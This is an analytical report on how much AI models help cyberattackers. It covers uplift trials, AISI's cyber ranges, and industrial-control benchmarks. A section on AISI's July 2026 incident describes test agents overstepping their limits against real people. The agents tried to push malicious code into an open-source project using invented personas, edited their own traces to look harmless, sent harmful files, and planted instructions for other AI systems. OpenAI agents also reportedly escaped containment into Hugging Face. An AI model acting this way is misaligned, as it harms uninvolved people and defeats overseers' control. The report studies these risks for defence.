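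Two studies of hacking competitions suggest instead that AI helps skilled people more. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts gave AI better instructions with more technical detail, while novices' poor instructions led to errors and failed tasks. Hack The Box, the company whose site hosted Meta's exercises, compared AI-assisted teams with human teams in a live event and reported major speed advantages for elite AI-assisted teams. Neither study assigned AI at random, so strong teams that used AI may have been faster to begin with. Hack The Box also sells training to the companies its report addresses.

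How much AI helps novices probably depends on the kind of AI. A chatbot's usefulness depends on the questions it is given, which favours people who know what to ask. The agents that Sperisen and colleagues ran on RAND's exercises needed no security knowledge from the user. If that holds elsewhere, novices have more to gain from agents than from the chatbots in RAND's trial.

### What could hide uplift, and what could exaggerate it

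Trials that use old models can understate the uplift from newer ones. Every model that RAND named dates from 2025, and the agents of April 2026 did far better on the same exercises. (One of those agents benefited from progress that a different model had already made on a target, so some of the times and costs may be understated.) Measurements of people's skill with AI also go out of date. An AI company employee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift today and succeed after six months of practice. Another interviewee complained that readers often confuse how well people can use AI now with how well they will use the same model in a few years. A trial measures only how well people use it now, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well they will use it later.

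Refusals also cause trials to underestimate the uplift for attackers who can get around them or who use a model that seldom refuses. For people using the ordinary product, refusals are part of the effect that a trial should measure. Refusal rates can change during a study. One interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity trial noticed that a model began to refuse more often after an update, though its name stayed the same. Participants who start in September may then be using a different tool from those who start in December.

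Members of the control group may cheat, for example by opening a chatbot on a phone, which would also make AI look less useful. Researchers can limit this by using locked-down laptops or letting people admit to it afterwards without penalty. Yu's team recorded the screens of the attack machines, which makes cheating harder, but the recordings would not show someone using a phone.

Trials that compare people using a new AI model with people using no AI overstate what the model adds for attackers who already use an older one. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, mostly in mainland China, and 159 had used AI for the work in the previous year. This suggests that very few working testers, and probably fewer and fewer attackers, work without AI as the control group does. Control group members who have come to rely on AI may also do worse without it than people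 who never did, which would exaggerate the uplift further.

Participants know whether they have AI, so researchers can't conceal it as they can conceal who gets a placebo in a drug trial. Those without AI may get discouraged, and those with it may try harder because they expect it to work. These expectations can inflate the measured effect of AI, although real attackers have them too.

Using volunteers could bias a trial's estimate of uplift in either direction. Volunteers have less at stake than criminals or intelligence officers and may stop before they get all the help the AI can give, which would make the estimate too low. But if some of the early gains in RAND's trial came from encouragement, the trial would overstate how much AI helps attackers who are already determined. Paskov and colleagues note that the people security researchers most want to understand are often impossible to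 recruit.

A trial's time limit can also exaggerate or hide uplift. If a task takes people ten hours alone and six with AI, only the people with AI succeed in an eight-hour trial. In a two-week trial, everyone succeeds and AI only saves four hours. The longer trial is more realistic for an attacker who can spend six months inside a power company. An eight-hour limit hides uplift when a task takes more than eight hours even with AI, because both groups fail. This may have happened on RAND's harder chains.

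Exercises mostly overstate how much AI would help in a real attack, because their designers include weaknesses that someone can find in the time available, and no security team is trying to remove the participants from the system. Exercises can also miss uplift, because each one covers only a few routes of attack. One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others.

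Yu's simulated network, with its business applications, databases and Windows and Linux machines, somewhat resembles a ministry's office systems, so the gains from AI there are a reasonable but provisional warning for government IT. It is harder to judge from any of these trials how much AI would help someone attack a water plant or a substation, because participants attacked only ordinary computers.

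## Tests of AI agents on simulated networks

Yu and colleagues had a model attack their simulated company unsupervised in a single run. It scored above the average for people using AI but never reached an internal system. Evaluators test what agents can do alone on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attack or defence. They give the agent a starting point and a goal, then leave it to work for hours or days. AISI has tested successive models this way. In early 2026, the best of them got about halfway through an easy range. By December, AISI had reported two models that solved a much harder range in every run they completed.

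### How a range is built and scored

The builders of a range set up virtual computers, install ordinary services on them, divide them into sections as a company would, and usually plant vulnerabilities that lead from one machine to the next. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it has about 20 machines in four sections and an attack chain of 32 steps. The agent starts on the network without any passwords and must take control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

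AISI records how many of the 32 steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end. It also caps the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) that the agent can read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the cap as 100 million tokens per attempt, including everything the agent rereads. When the record of the agent's work gets too long, the software replaces the older parts with the model's own summary. The agent finds out whether it has reached the final goal, but gets no hints about partial progress.

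A capture-the-flag puzzle tests one skill at a time. On a range, the agent also has to decide where to go next, keep track of what it found many steps ago, and recover when something fails. Small differences in reliability add up over a chain that long. If an agent had the same chance p of getting past each of the 32 steps, then

P(finishing) = p³²

At p = 90% the agent would finish about 3% of the time, at 95% about 19%, and at 99% about 72%. Someone who tested the steps separately would see a modest improvement from 90% to 99% and might miss that the agent now usually finishes. The formula is too simple, since real agents can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others, but it suggests why progress on ranges can look sudden.

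Models can also rank differently on puzzles and ranges. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's puzzles, but on the ranges it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI notes that the record of a stalled run isn't enough to tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long task.

### Results on The Last Ones

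Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview's results varied widely between attempts. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it finished. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly better than Opus 4.6, so most of the improvement came from the three complete runs.

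OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet, reported that it succeeded in two of ten attempts. By May, AISI had reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range with industrial equipment. AISI concludes that capability can increase sharply between versions of a model that share a name.

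Ten attempts are too few to measure the jump from three to six well. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. There is much stronger evidence for the change from no model finishing to several finishing. Later models continued the trend. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in the summer that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

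Results also depend on the token cap. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more. McFadyen and colleagues also found that larger token budgets raised scores substantially across several kinds of test, including cybersecurity, and that newer models benefited most. A test with a small budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is. The researchers recommend publishing results over a range of budgets. Such a range indicates what attackers could do with little money as well as with a lot.

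A full attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85 at the companies' advertised prices. AISI estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, but it did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. Many attempts with a weaker model may not achieve as much as one with a stronger model. In McFadyen and colleagues' software and mathematics tests, splitting a budget among separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works step by step in a lasting environment, and a network is that kind of environment.

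The range was also an easy target because it had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and the agent was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against good defences. The finding about weakly defended systems may be the relevant one for a small town's water office.

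### How AISI estimates the doubling time

AISI bases its much-quoted estimates of how fast cyber capability grows on its puzzles rather than its ranges, because it had only two ranges at the time, too few to fit a trend. It assigns each puzzle a length, which is the time a human expert would take to solve it. Experts completed and timed just over a third of the puzzles, and AISI uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then gives each model 2.5 million tokens per puzzle and calculates the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes.

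To get a trend, AISI takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months since the start, and D is the doubling time. If D is eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year. If D is 4.7 months, the February 2026 estimate, it would grow to about 94 minutes.

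Part of the fall from 8 to 4.7 months may come from the choice of period. The newer figure covers only the time since late 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. The older figure also covers earlier years, when growth was slower, and AISI called it an upper bound in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The fall is therefore good evidence that growth was faster after 2024, but weak evidence that anything changed between November and February.

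Two other groups have found similar rates. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This agreement lends the estimates some support, but all three use much the same method. They measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so a flaw in that measure could affect them all.

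AISI left out one model at a time to check whether any single model was driving its result, and the pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The shortage of long puzzles is a bigger problem. Only six take experts eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few people have been timed on any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and solved the sixth reliably once AISI lifted the token cap. Puzzles that a model always solves can't measure how much more it could do, so AISI could not tell whether these two models had started a faster trend.

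The 2.5-million-token cap is a fortieth of what AISI allows on its ranges, and it makes every model look weaker than it is. AISI keeps the cap because without it the newest models succeed too often for the doubling time to be calculated reliably. The doubling time therefore tracks the pace of progress under fixed conditions reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what a given model can do for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

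### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was becoming too easy, so AISI built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on the hardest, Zero Energy. This range imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. It took five months to design, build and secure.

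The builders of Zero Energy planted no route through its network, unlike The Last Ones, where an agent can count on a path existing. Agents on Zero Energy therefore had to find weaknesses that the builders had not intended. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and automated security software on the machines. AISI gave each agent only the objective of gaining administrator control over the research part of the network.

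AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time per solve | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost per solve | $168 | $429 | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Most headlines used the figure from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

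Even with twelve successes in twelve attempts, the model's true success rate could be below 100%. A model that solved this range 74% of the time would have about one chance in 40 of succeeding twelve times in a row, so the true rate is probably higher than 74%. Repeating the test on the same network can't show how often the model would succeed on a different one. Yu's trial has the same weakness.

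Older tests did not predict the large gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had led on The Last Ones but failed every attempt on Zero Energy, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. The two models also performed similarly on individual network-attack challenges. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared them in September in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%.

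AISI thinks the difference was that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its earlier ranges. Those ranges rewarded agents for finding a planted weakness, which gave them less reason to do research. Some of the change in behaviour may therefore come from the new test, but GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same test and made no progress.

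### How far the result reaches

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get them to do. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that the released model had tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help. Someone who stole the model or got around its safeguards would be working under conditions closer to the test's than an ordinary customer would.

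The agents had no passwords, but a mistake in the network's configuration also helped them by letting them reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. In Murray and colleagues' attack-chain calculation, the error set the chance of success at one early stage to 100%. If the agents would have passed that stage half the time without the error, they would have solved the range in about half their runs. AISI plans to test agents with and without a foothold separately in the next version of the range.

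Real attackers often start with a foothold because they have tricked an employee or bought a stolen password. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers got in with infected documents. Zero Energy tested the stage after attackers get in, which used to take skilled people days or weeks, so starting the test from a foothold weakens the result less than it may seem.

It matters more that no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them, although automated security software was running. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, and a well-staffed security team might notice something in that time. A small utility might not, especially if the run started on a Friday evening and ended on Saturday morning, when few staff would be working.

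There is a little evidence on how much defenders would help. Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools, reports that attacking agents succeeded every time on an undefended range, but between 0% and 55% of the time once the company added AI defenders. The company has an interest in that result, and the success rates vary so widely that they mainly show that the details of the defence matter. Irregular's tests also suggest that the newest models have not improved equally at everything. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of challenges about avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A model that has become much better at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection is more dangerous to organisations that don't monitor their networks than to those that do.

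Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI's results appear to contradict this, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy may have been easier to attack than a carefully maintained real network. Zorz notes that AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

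Zero Energy was also smaller than most real networks, had no cloud services or real users, and contained none of the forgotten old equipment that accumulates in a large organisation. A smaller network gives an attacker less to search, but also fewer weaknesses to find. Real users reuse passwords and click on malicious links, so a government department with thousands of users and a twenty-year-old payroll system might be easier to break into than Zero Energy. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve them.

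AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would add to a human attacker's own abilities. The uplift ratio of Vaccaro and colleagues would be infinite for someone who could only start an agent and whose only alternative was GPT-5.6 Sol with the same budget, because that older model never succeeded. A skilled state team that could already break into such a network might mostly save labour. At $168 per solve, though, that team could try a hundred networks like this one for less than $17,000.

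AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, because they met the criterion about novel attacks on hardened targets. A single simulated office network cannot test the other criterion, which concerns zero-day exploits.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in AI models changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

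Taking systems off the internet helps a treatment plant as much as an office, but a plant that has to wait for its next outage cannot install fixes within hours. Fixes for known vulnerabilities also would not by themselves stop an agent that finds new ones, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

After a model beat the range, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", in a post quoted by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI has raised its forecasts several times this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

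No one knows how long only a few companies will have models with such abilities. AISI estimated in the summer that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the same lag holds after GPT-6 Astra's release in September, an open-weight model would be able to solve Zero Energy roughly between January and April 2027. AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight developers could match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring, and the Astra models have since made another.

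### AISI's agents on the open internet

AISI turned off internet access for Zero Energy. In a July 2026 test with internet access on, AI agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network had targeted real people and organisations.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions by models in AISI's own tests. AISI was comparing an old range with a new one and had run seven models 122 times in total. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then went through the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, which had begun on 25 July.

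Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, software that volunteers maintain and anyone can use. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

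None of the most serious attempts worked, and AISI has found no evidence of harm outside the test. A human reviewer rejected the code. A member of the public who received suspicious material opened it in a secure environment. AISI says several attempts came close to working and that stopping them depended on people being careful, since no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

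Nobody had told the agents to do any of this or told them not to. AISI says it had previously seemed unnecessary to give models trained to behave well such a prohibition. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted limits, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI thinks they were pursuing the goal they had been given and took whatever routes they found. It can't say with confidence when an agent knew that it was dealing with real people and when it thought they were part of the exercise.

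The counts are a poor guide to how often this will happen. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included such actions, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs influenced one another, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it did for Zero Energy.

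The incident adds evidence of how agents fare when other people are present. The Last Ones, a simulated network, had no maintainer who could refuse them. On the real internet, the agents tried and failed to deceive a volunteer, and unusual traffic revealed them, though only after about three days. AISI has since tightened its control over internet access and begun adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It also checks more carefully that agents can solve a task by the intended route.

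### The Hugging Face and Australian cases

AISI's agents used internet access that AISI had given them and did not break out of their test environment. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke out of theirs and compromised systems at Hugging Face. That incident was a more serious containment failure and stronger evidence of capability, because Hugging Face was a working company that had not agreed to take part and had planted nothing for an agent to find.

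OpenAI says that Astra, which it later rated Critical, was not involved in the break-in. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". Breaking into a real company therefore did not require the kind of model that solved Zero Energy. But one intrusion is not enough to estimate a success rate, and an agent that can move freely between targets can end up at whichever is easiest.

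In a case more directly related to government systems, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public government information. This alone does not show that the agent defeated any protection, since non-public information sometimes sits on a server that anyone can reach. If that happened here, the case is better evidence of how widely agents search than of how well they break into systems, though the difference would matter little to the people whose information was accessed.

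Many targets in these incidents seem to have been weak. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, and that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Basic means were also enough for the CyberAv3ngers group in 2023. According to the article, by late September nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of software fixes issued since June.

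None of these cases measures uplift, because no attacker was trying to use the AI. They do suggest that the hard range differs from real-world conditions in an important way. An agent on Zero Energy was confined to one well-protected target, while an agent on the internet can search thousands of organisations for one that has left a password exposed. For a utility with few staff and old equipment, this kind of search may be the more immediate danger, and it needs a much less capable model.

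## Tests on industrial control systems

The cyber ranges that AI agents have beaten most convincingly imitate office networks. An attacker who wants to stop a pump has to get from the office network into operational technology (OT) and then make the equipment do something it shouldn't. In 2026, several groups tested whether AI models can do this, and their results differ widely. Three models succeeded at planning industrial attacks about nine times in ten, while another needed an expert's guidance over several days to adapt one existing exploit.

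### Why OT needs its own tests

Language models learn mostly from text and code on the internet, which contains far more about web servers than about the controllers in an electrical substation. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) point out in *CritBench* that ordinary hacking tests usually run on standard systems, where error messages show an agent what went wrong. Industrial equipment has its own communication protocols, and a controller may answer a bad request with only a number. Much of the equipment is also old, rare or expensive, so researchers and attackers can't always find a copy to practise on.

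Getting into a PLC doesn't guarantee a physical effect. A PLC constantly rereads its sensors and recalculates what its pumps and valves should do. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a PLC may accept an intruder's value that doesn't affect the process, or may overwrite the value a moment later. An intruder who wants a particular result has to understand the process well enough to get that result despite the controller's constant corrections.

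Recent attacks suggest that few intruders have this understanding. The security company Kaspersky catalogued about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026, and most used familiar methods such as phishing and ransomware. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the few attacks that reached machinery differed mainly in whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. One attacker did, and destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, which engineers spent most of a week rebuilding. If AI could supply that knowledge, it would remove the bottleneck that kept sabotage low in the invented water-plant example.

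Mistakes also have more serious consequences in OT. If an agent crashes a server on a simulated network, the tester can reset it. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so a failed attack may still interrupt a service, and a wrong command can destroy the device that receives it.

### Planning an attack on paper

Early tests mostly consisted of questions. According to *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), one of these, SECURE, evaluated seven models, including GPT-4, on six sets of tasks with an emphasis on industrial control systems and showed substantial gaps in their performance. Such tests measure knowledge, much of which a patient person could look up.

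The security company Frenos set a harder task in October 2026. Its researchers gave ten AI models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a given objective. The study included almost 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, gives these success rates:

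| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Nobody carried out these plans. A plan that looks sound can still fail because a password has changed or the controller corrects the value the plan relies on. The models also started with information about the target that a real attacker would first have to gather. For the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, that may have taken six months.

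Surprisingly, three supposedly frontier models did no better than a model anyone can download. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had about 250, and the gap between 31.9% and 36.2% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between those models and the best three could not. Refusals might explain the frontier models' low scores, since a capable model that declines to plan an attack scores the same as a model that can't. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders can't check this or compare the scores with the same models' results elsewhere.

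The 36.2% matters because an open-weight model has no account monitoring and nobody can withdraw it. Someone who asked it for three plans would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one good one, if the attempts were independent. They would still have to recognise the good plan, which takes some of the expertise the model was supposed to replace. An agent solving a hacking puzzle can check immediately whether it has found the hidden text, but there is no similar check on a plan for attacking a water plant until someone tries it.

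Frenos sells security testing for OT, so it benefits when operators worry about attacks like these. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to want the method and model names published. The models may even be capable of higher scores. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have improved the results.

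### Cooling Tower and a simulated substation

In AISI's Cooling Tower test, the agent must carry out the attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes it as a seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. As in The Last Ones, the agent starts inside an undefended network.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed to finish the range in April 2026. They got stuck on the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial ones. AISI therefore warned against concluding from this result that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial systems.

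AISI reported in May that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished the Cooling Tower range in three of ten attempts. The model could clearly complete the industrial steps once it reached them. How reliably it could do so is less certain, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and some of the seven failures may have happened on the office systems. The stronger Astra models solved Zero Energy later in the year, but that range is an office network, so the result can't be used to update the Cooling Tower figure.

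Cooling Tower has seven steps, while The Last Ones has 32. The same version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. If every step within a range were equally hard, the model would have passed each step 98% of the time in The Last Ones and 84% of the time in Cooling Tower. The steps in Cooling Tower are therefore harder on average, though this may only be because AISI divided the work into larger steps.

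CritBench, a benchmark by Keppler and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tests industrial skills separately from office ones. Its 81 tasks are about digital substations, where networked devices control and protect high-voltage equipment. Thirty tasks involve reading configuration files, 30 involve analysing recorded network traffic, and 21 require the agent to interact with a live simulated device, for example by operating a circuit breaker. The team checks the device's state instead of relying on the agent's report of what it did.

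They ran five models with and without a set of tools that translate a simple request into a correctly formed message to the equipment:

| Model | Configuration files, no special tools | Live device, no special tools | Live device, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
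| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

Most of the models already had knowledge of how substations' self-descriptions work, but they lacked a reliable way to act on a live device, which the tools largely provided. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, solved a quarter of the live tasks without the tools and four-fifths with them. Keppler and colleagues also write that the tasks with the most serious effects had low success rates. For GPT-5.1, that can only refer to runs without the tools, because it scored 98% with them and so failed almost no tasks.

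This kind of barrier is unlikely to last, because someone only has to write the tools once. The Astra models built and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, so newer agents may not need people to write tools for them. But the breaker in CritBench is an entry in a program's memory, so no electricity flows through it and no grid operator notices when it opens.

### Real controllers and simulated plants

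Zhou and colleagues used real controllers instead of a simulated one. They connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to computer models of four physical processes, including a single water tank, a heater and a set of four connected tanks. The PLCs ran real control programs and responded as they would in a plant, but nothing could overflow or burn because the physical processes were simulated.

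The agent could reach the PLC over the network. It got a description of the process, limited readings from it and a harmful goal, such as holding a tank above a certain level. It did not get the controller's program, the protocol the controller used, or a list of what each stored value did. It had 100 actions and an hour to work these out. An attempt counted as a success only if the harmful state lasted 30 seconds without a break, according to records the agent could not see or alter.

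The researchers tested five models three times on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, for 240 runs in total. The agents succeeded in 75 of them, or 31%. One model accounts for about half of those successes:

| Stage reached | GPT 5.5 (48 runs) | Other four models (192 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Read data from the controller | 40 | 102 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 40 | 97 |
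| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 38 | 37 |

GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once on each of the 16 combinations, but in all three attempts on only nine. Once it had changed a relevant value, it almost always reached the goal. The other models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.7, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) reached the goal in 38% of the runs in which they changed a relevant value.

The agents first had to communicate with the PLC. On two of the PLCs, they read data in 118 of 120 runs. On the other two, they did so in only 24 of 120, and only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever succeeded. The agents had the same tools in every run, so the difference lies in the PLCs and in how well each model coped with an unfamiliar one. Unusual equipment slows agents down, but Zhou and colleagues advise operators not to rely on it for security, because an agent can work out the missing details as it goes. On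 one of the two difficult PLCs, most failed runs used all 100 allowed actions, so a higher limit might have led to more successes.

The second obstacle was the process itself. Of the runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 succeeded on the single tank, compared with 11 of 33 on the four connected tanks, where raising one level disturbs the others. In a further experiment on two of the controllers, giving agents more detailed readings from the process raised successes from 38 to 57 out of 90 runs. The extra readings helped agents see what their changes were doing, but made no difference to whether they could read data from the controller. Zhou and colleagues recommend that plants keep access to detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change anything, so that an intruder who gets one does not automatically get the other.

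The controllers' protective programs prevented the most extreme conditions but still allowed harmful ones. Real plants often have independent safety equipment as well. The researchers recommend such equipment for dangerous processes, on hardware that an intruder can't change through the same controller.

GPT 5.5's 38 successes in 40 runs are strong evidence that it can carry out one step of an attack, turning access to a controller into a chosen physical effect on a small process. They do not show that AI can supply the plant knowledge missing from the invented water-plant example, where 5% of intruders understood the plant they had entered. Zhou and colleagues told the agent what the process was and which harmful state to aim for, and each plant had one controller. An intruder in a real treatment works might face dozens of controllers with no explanation of what any of them does. The experiment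 also had no operator on duty, who could have shut the inlet by hand on seeing a tank fill unexpectedly.

### Equipment that moves and equipment that breaks

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, tested whether AI agents could attack physical machinery in an isolated laboratory. The agents had not seen the laboratory's industrial systems before. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that the agents achieved all eight of the firm's attack goals and moved a robot arm within minutes. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that they started from a compromised system at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also adapted when something blocked them.

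This is the clearest demonstration so far that an agent can start at a network's outer edge and go on to move machinery. It is weaker evidence that an agent can do this reliably, since a team can reach eight goals out of eight by trying each one many times. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has much the same commercial interest as Frenos. A plant operator would worry more about the 16 minutes than about the robot arm, because a response that depends on phoning an engineer at home may take longer than that.

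An experiment that the security company Forescout published in September 2026 went much less smoothly. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one PLC model and tested whether Anthropic's Claude could adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. This was harder than most software hacking because the researchers had no source code for the device and no way to look inside it while it ran.

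Claude succeeded with a lot of help. Sonnet 4.6, the first model the researchers tried, could crash the device but not take control of it, so they switched to Opus 4.6. A researcher steered the model away from dead ends, corrected its false leads and supplied technical context. Daniel dos Santos, who leads the company's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had needed help to focus on what to exploit and how. The final stage took 8 hours 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model usage. Once Claude had solved the main problem, it produced two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes.

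The researchers then asked it to extend the exploit so they could keep controlling the device remotely. One of its attempts destroyed the PLC.

Forescout concedes that without AI, the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply, and ended up with a working controller. If so, AI slowed the expert down. The experiment can't show whether a novice would have gained more, because Claude might never have finished without the expert's guidance.

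The cost is also high for a single device. Adapting exploits to 100 other PLC models at the same price would cost about $54,000. A well-funded attacker could pay that more easily than they could find the hundreds of hours of expert attention also required. Forescout argues that the result should be taken seriously because the need for expert attention has already fallen quickly for ordinary software and may fall for controllers too. That is plausible, particularly as Opus 4.6 was far from the strongest model by September. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would be more informative than extrapolating from this result.

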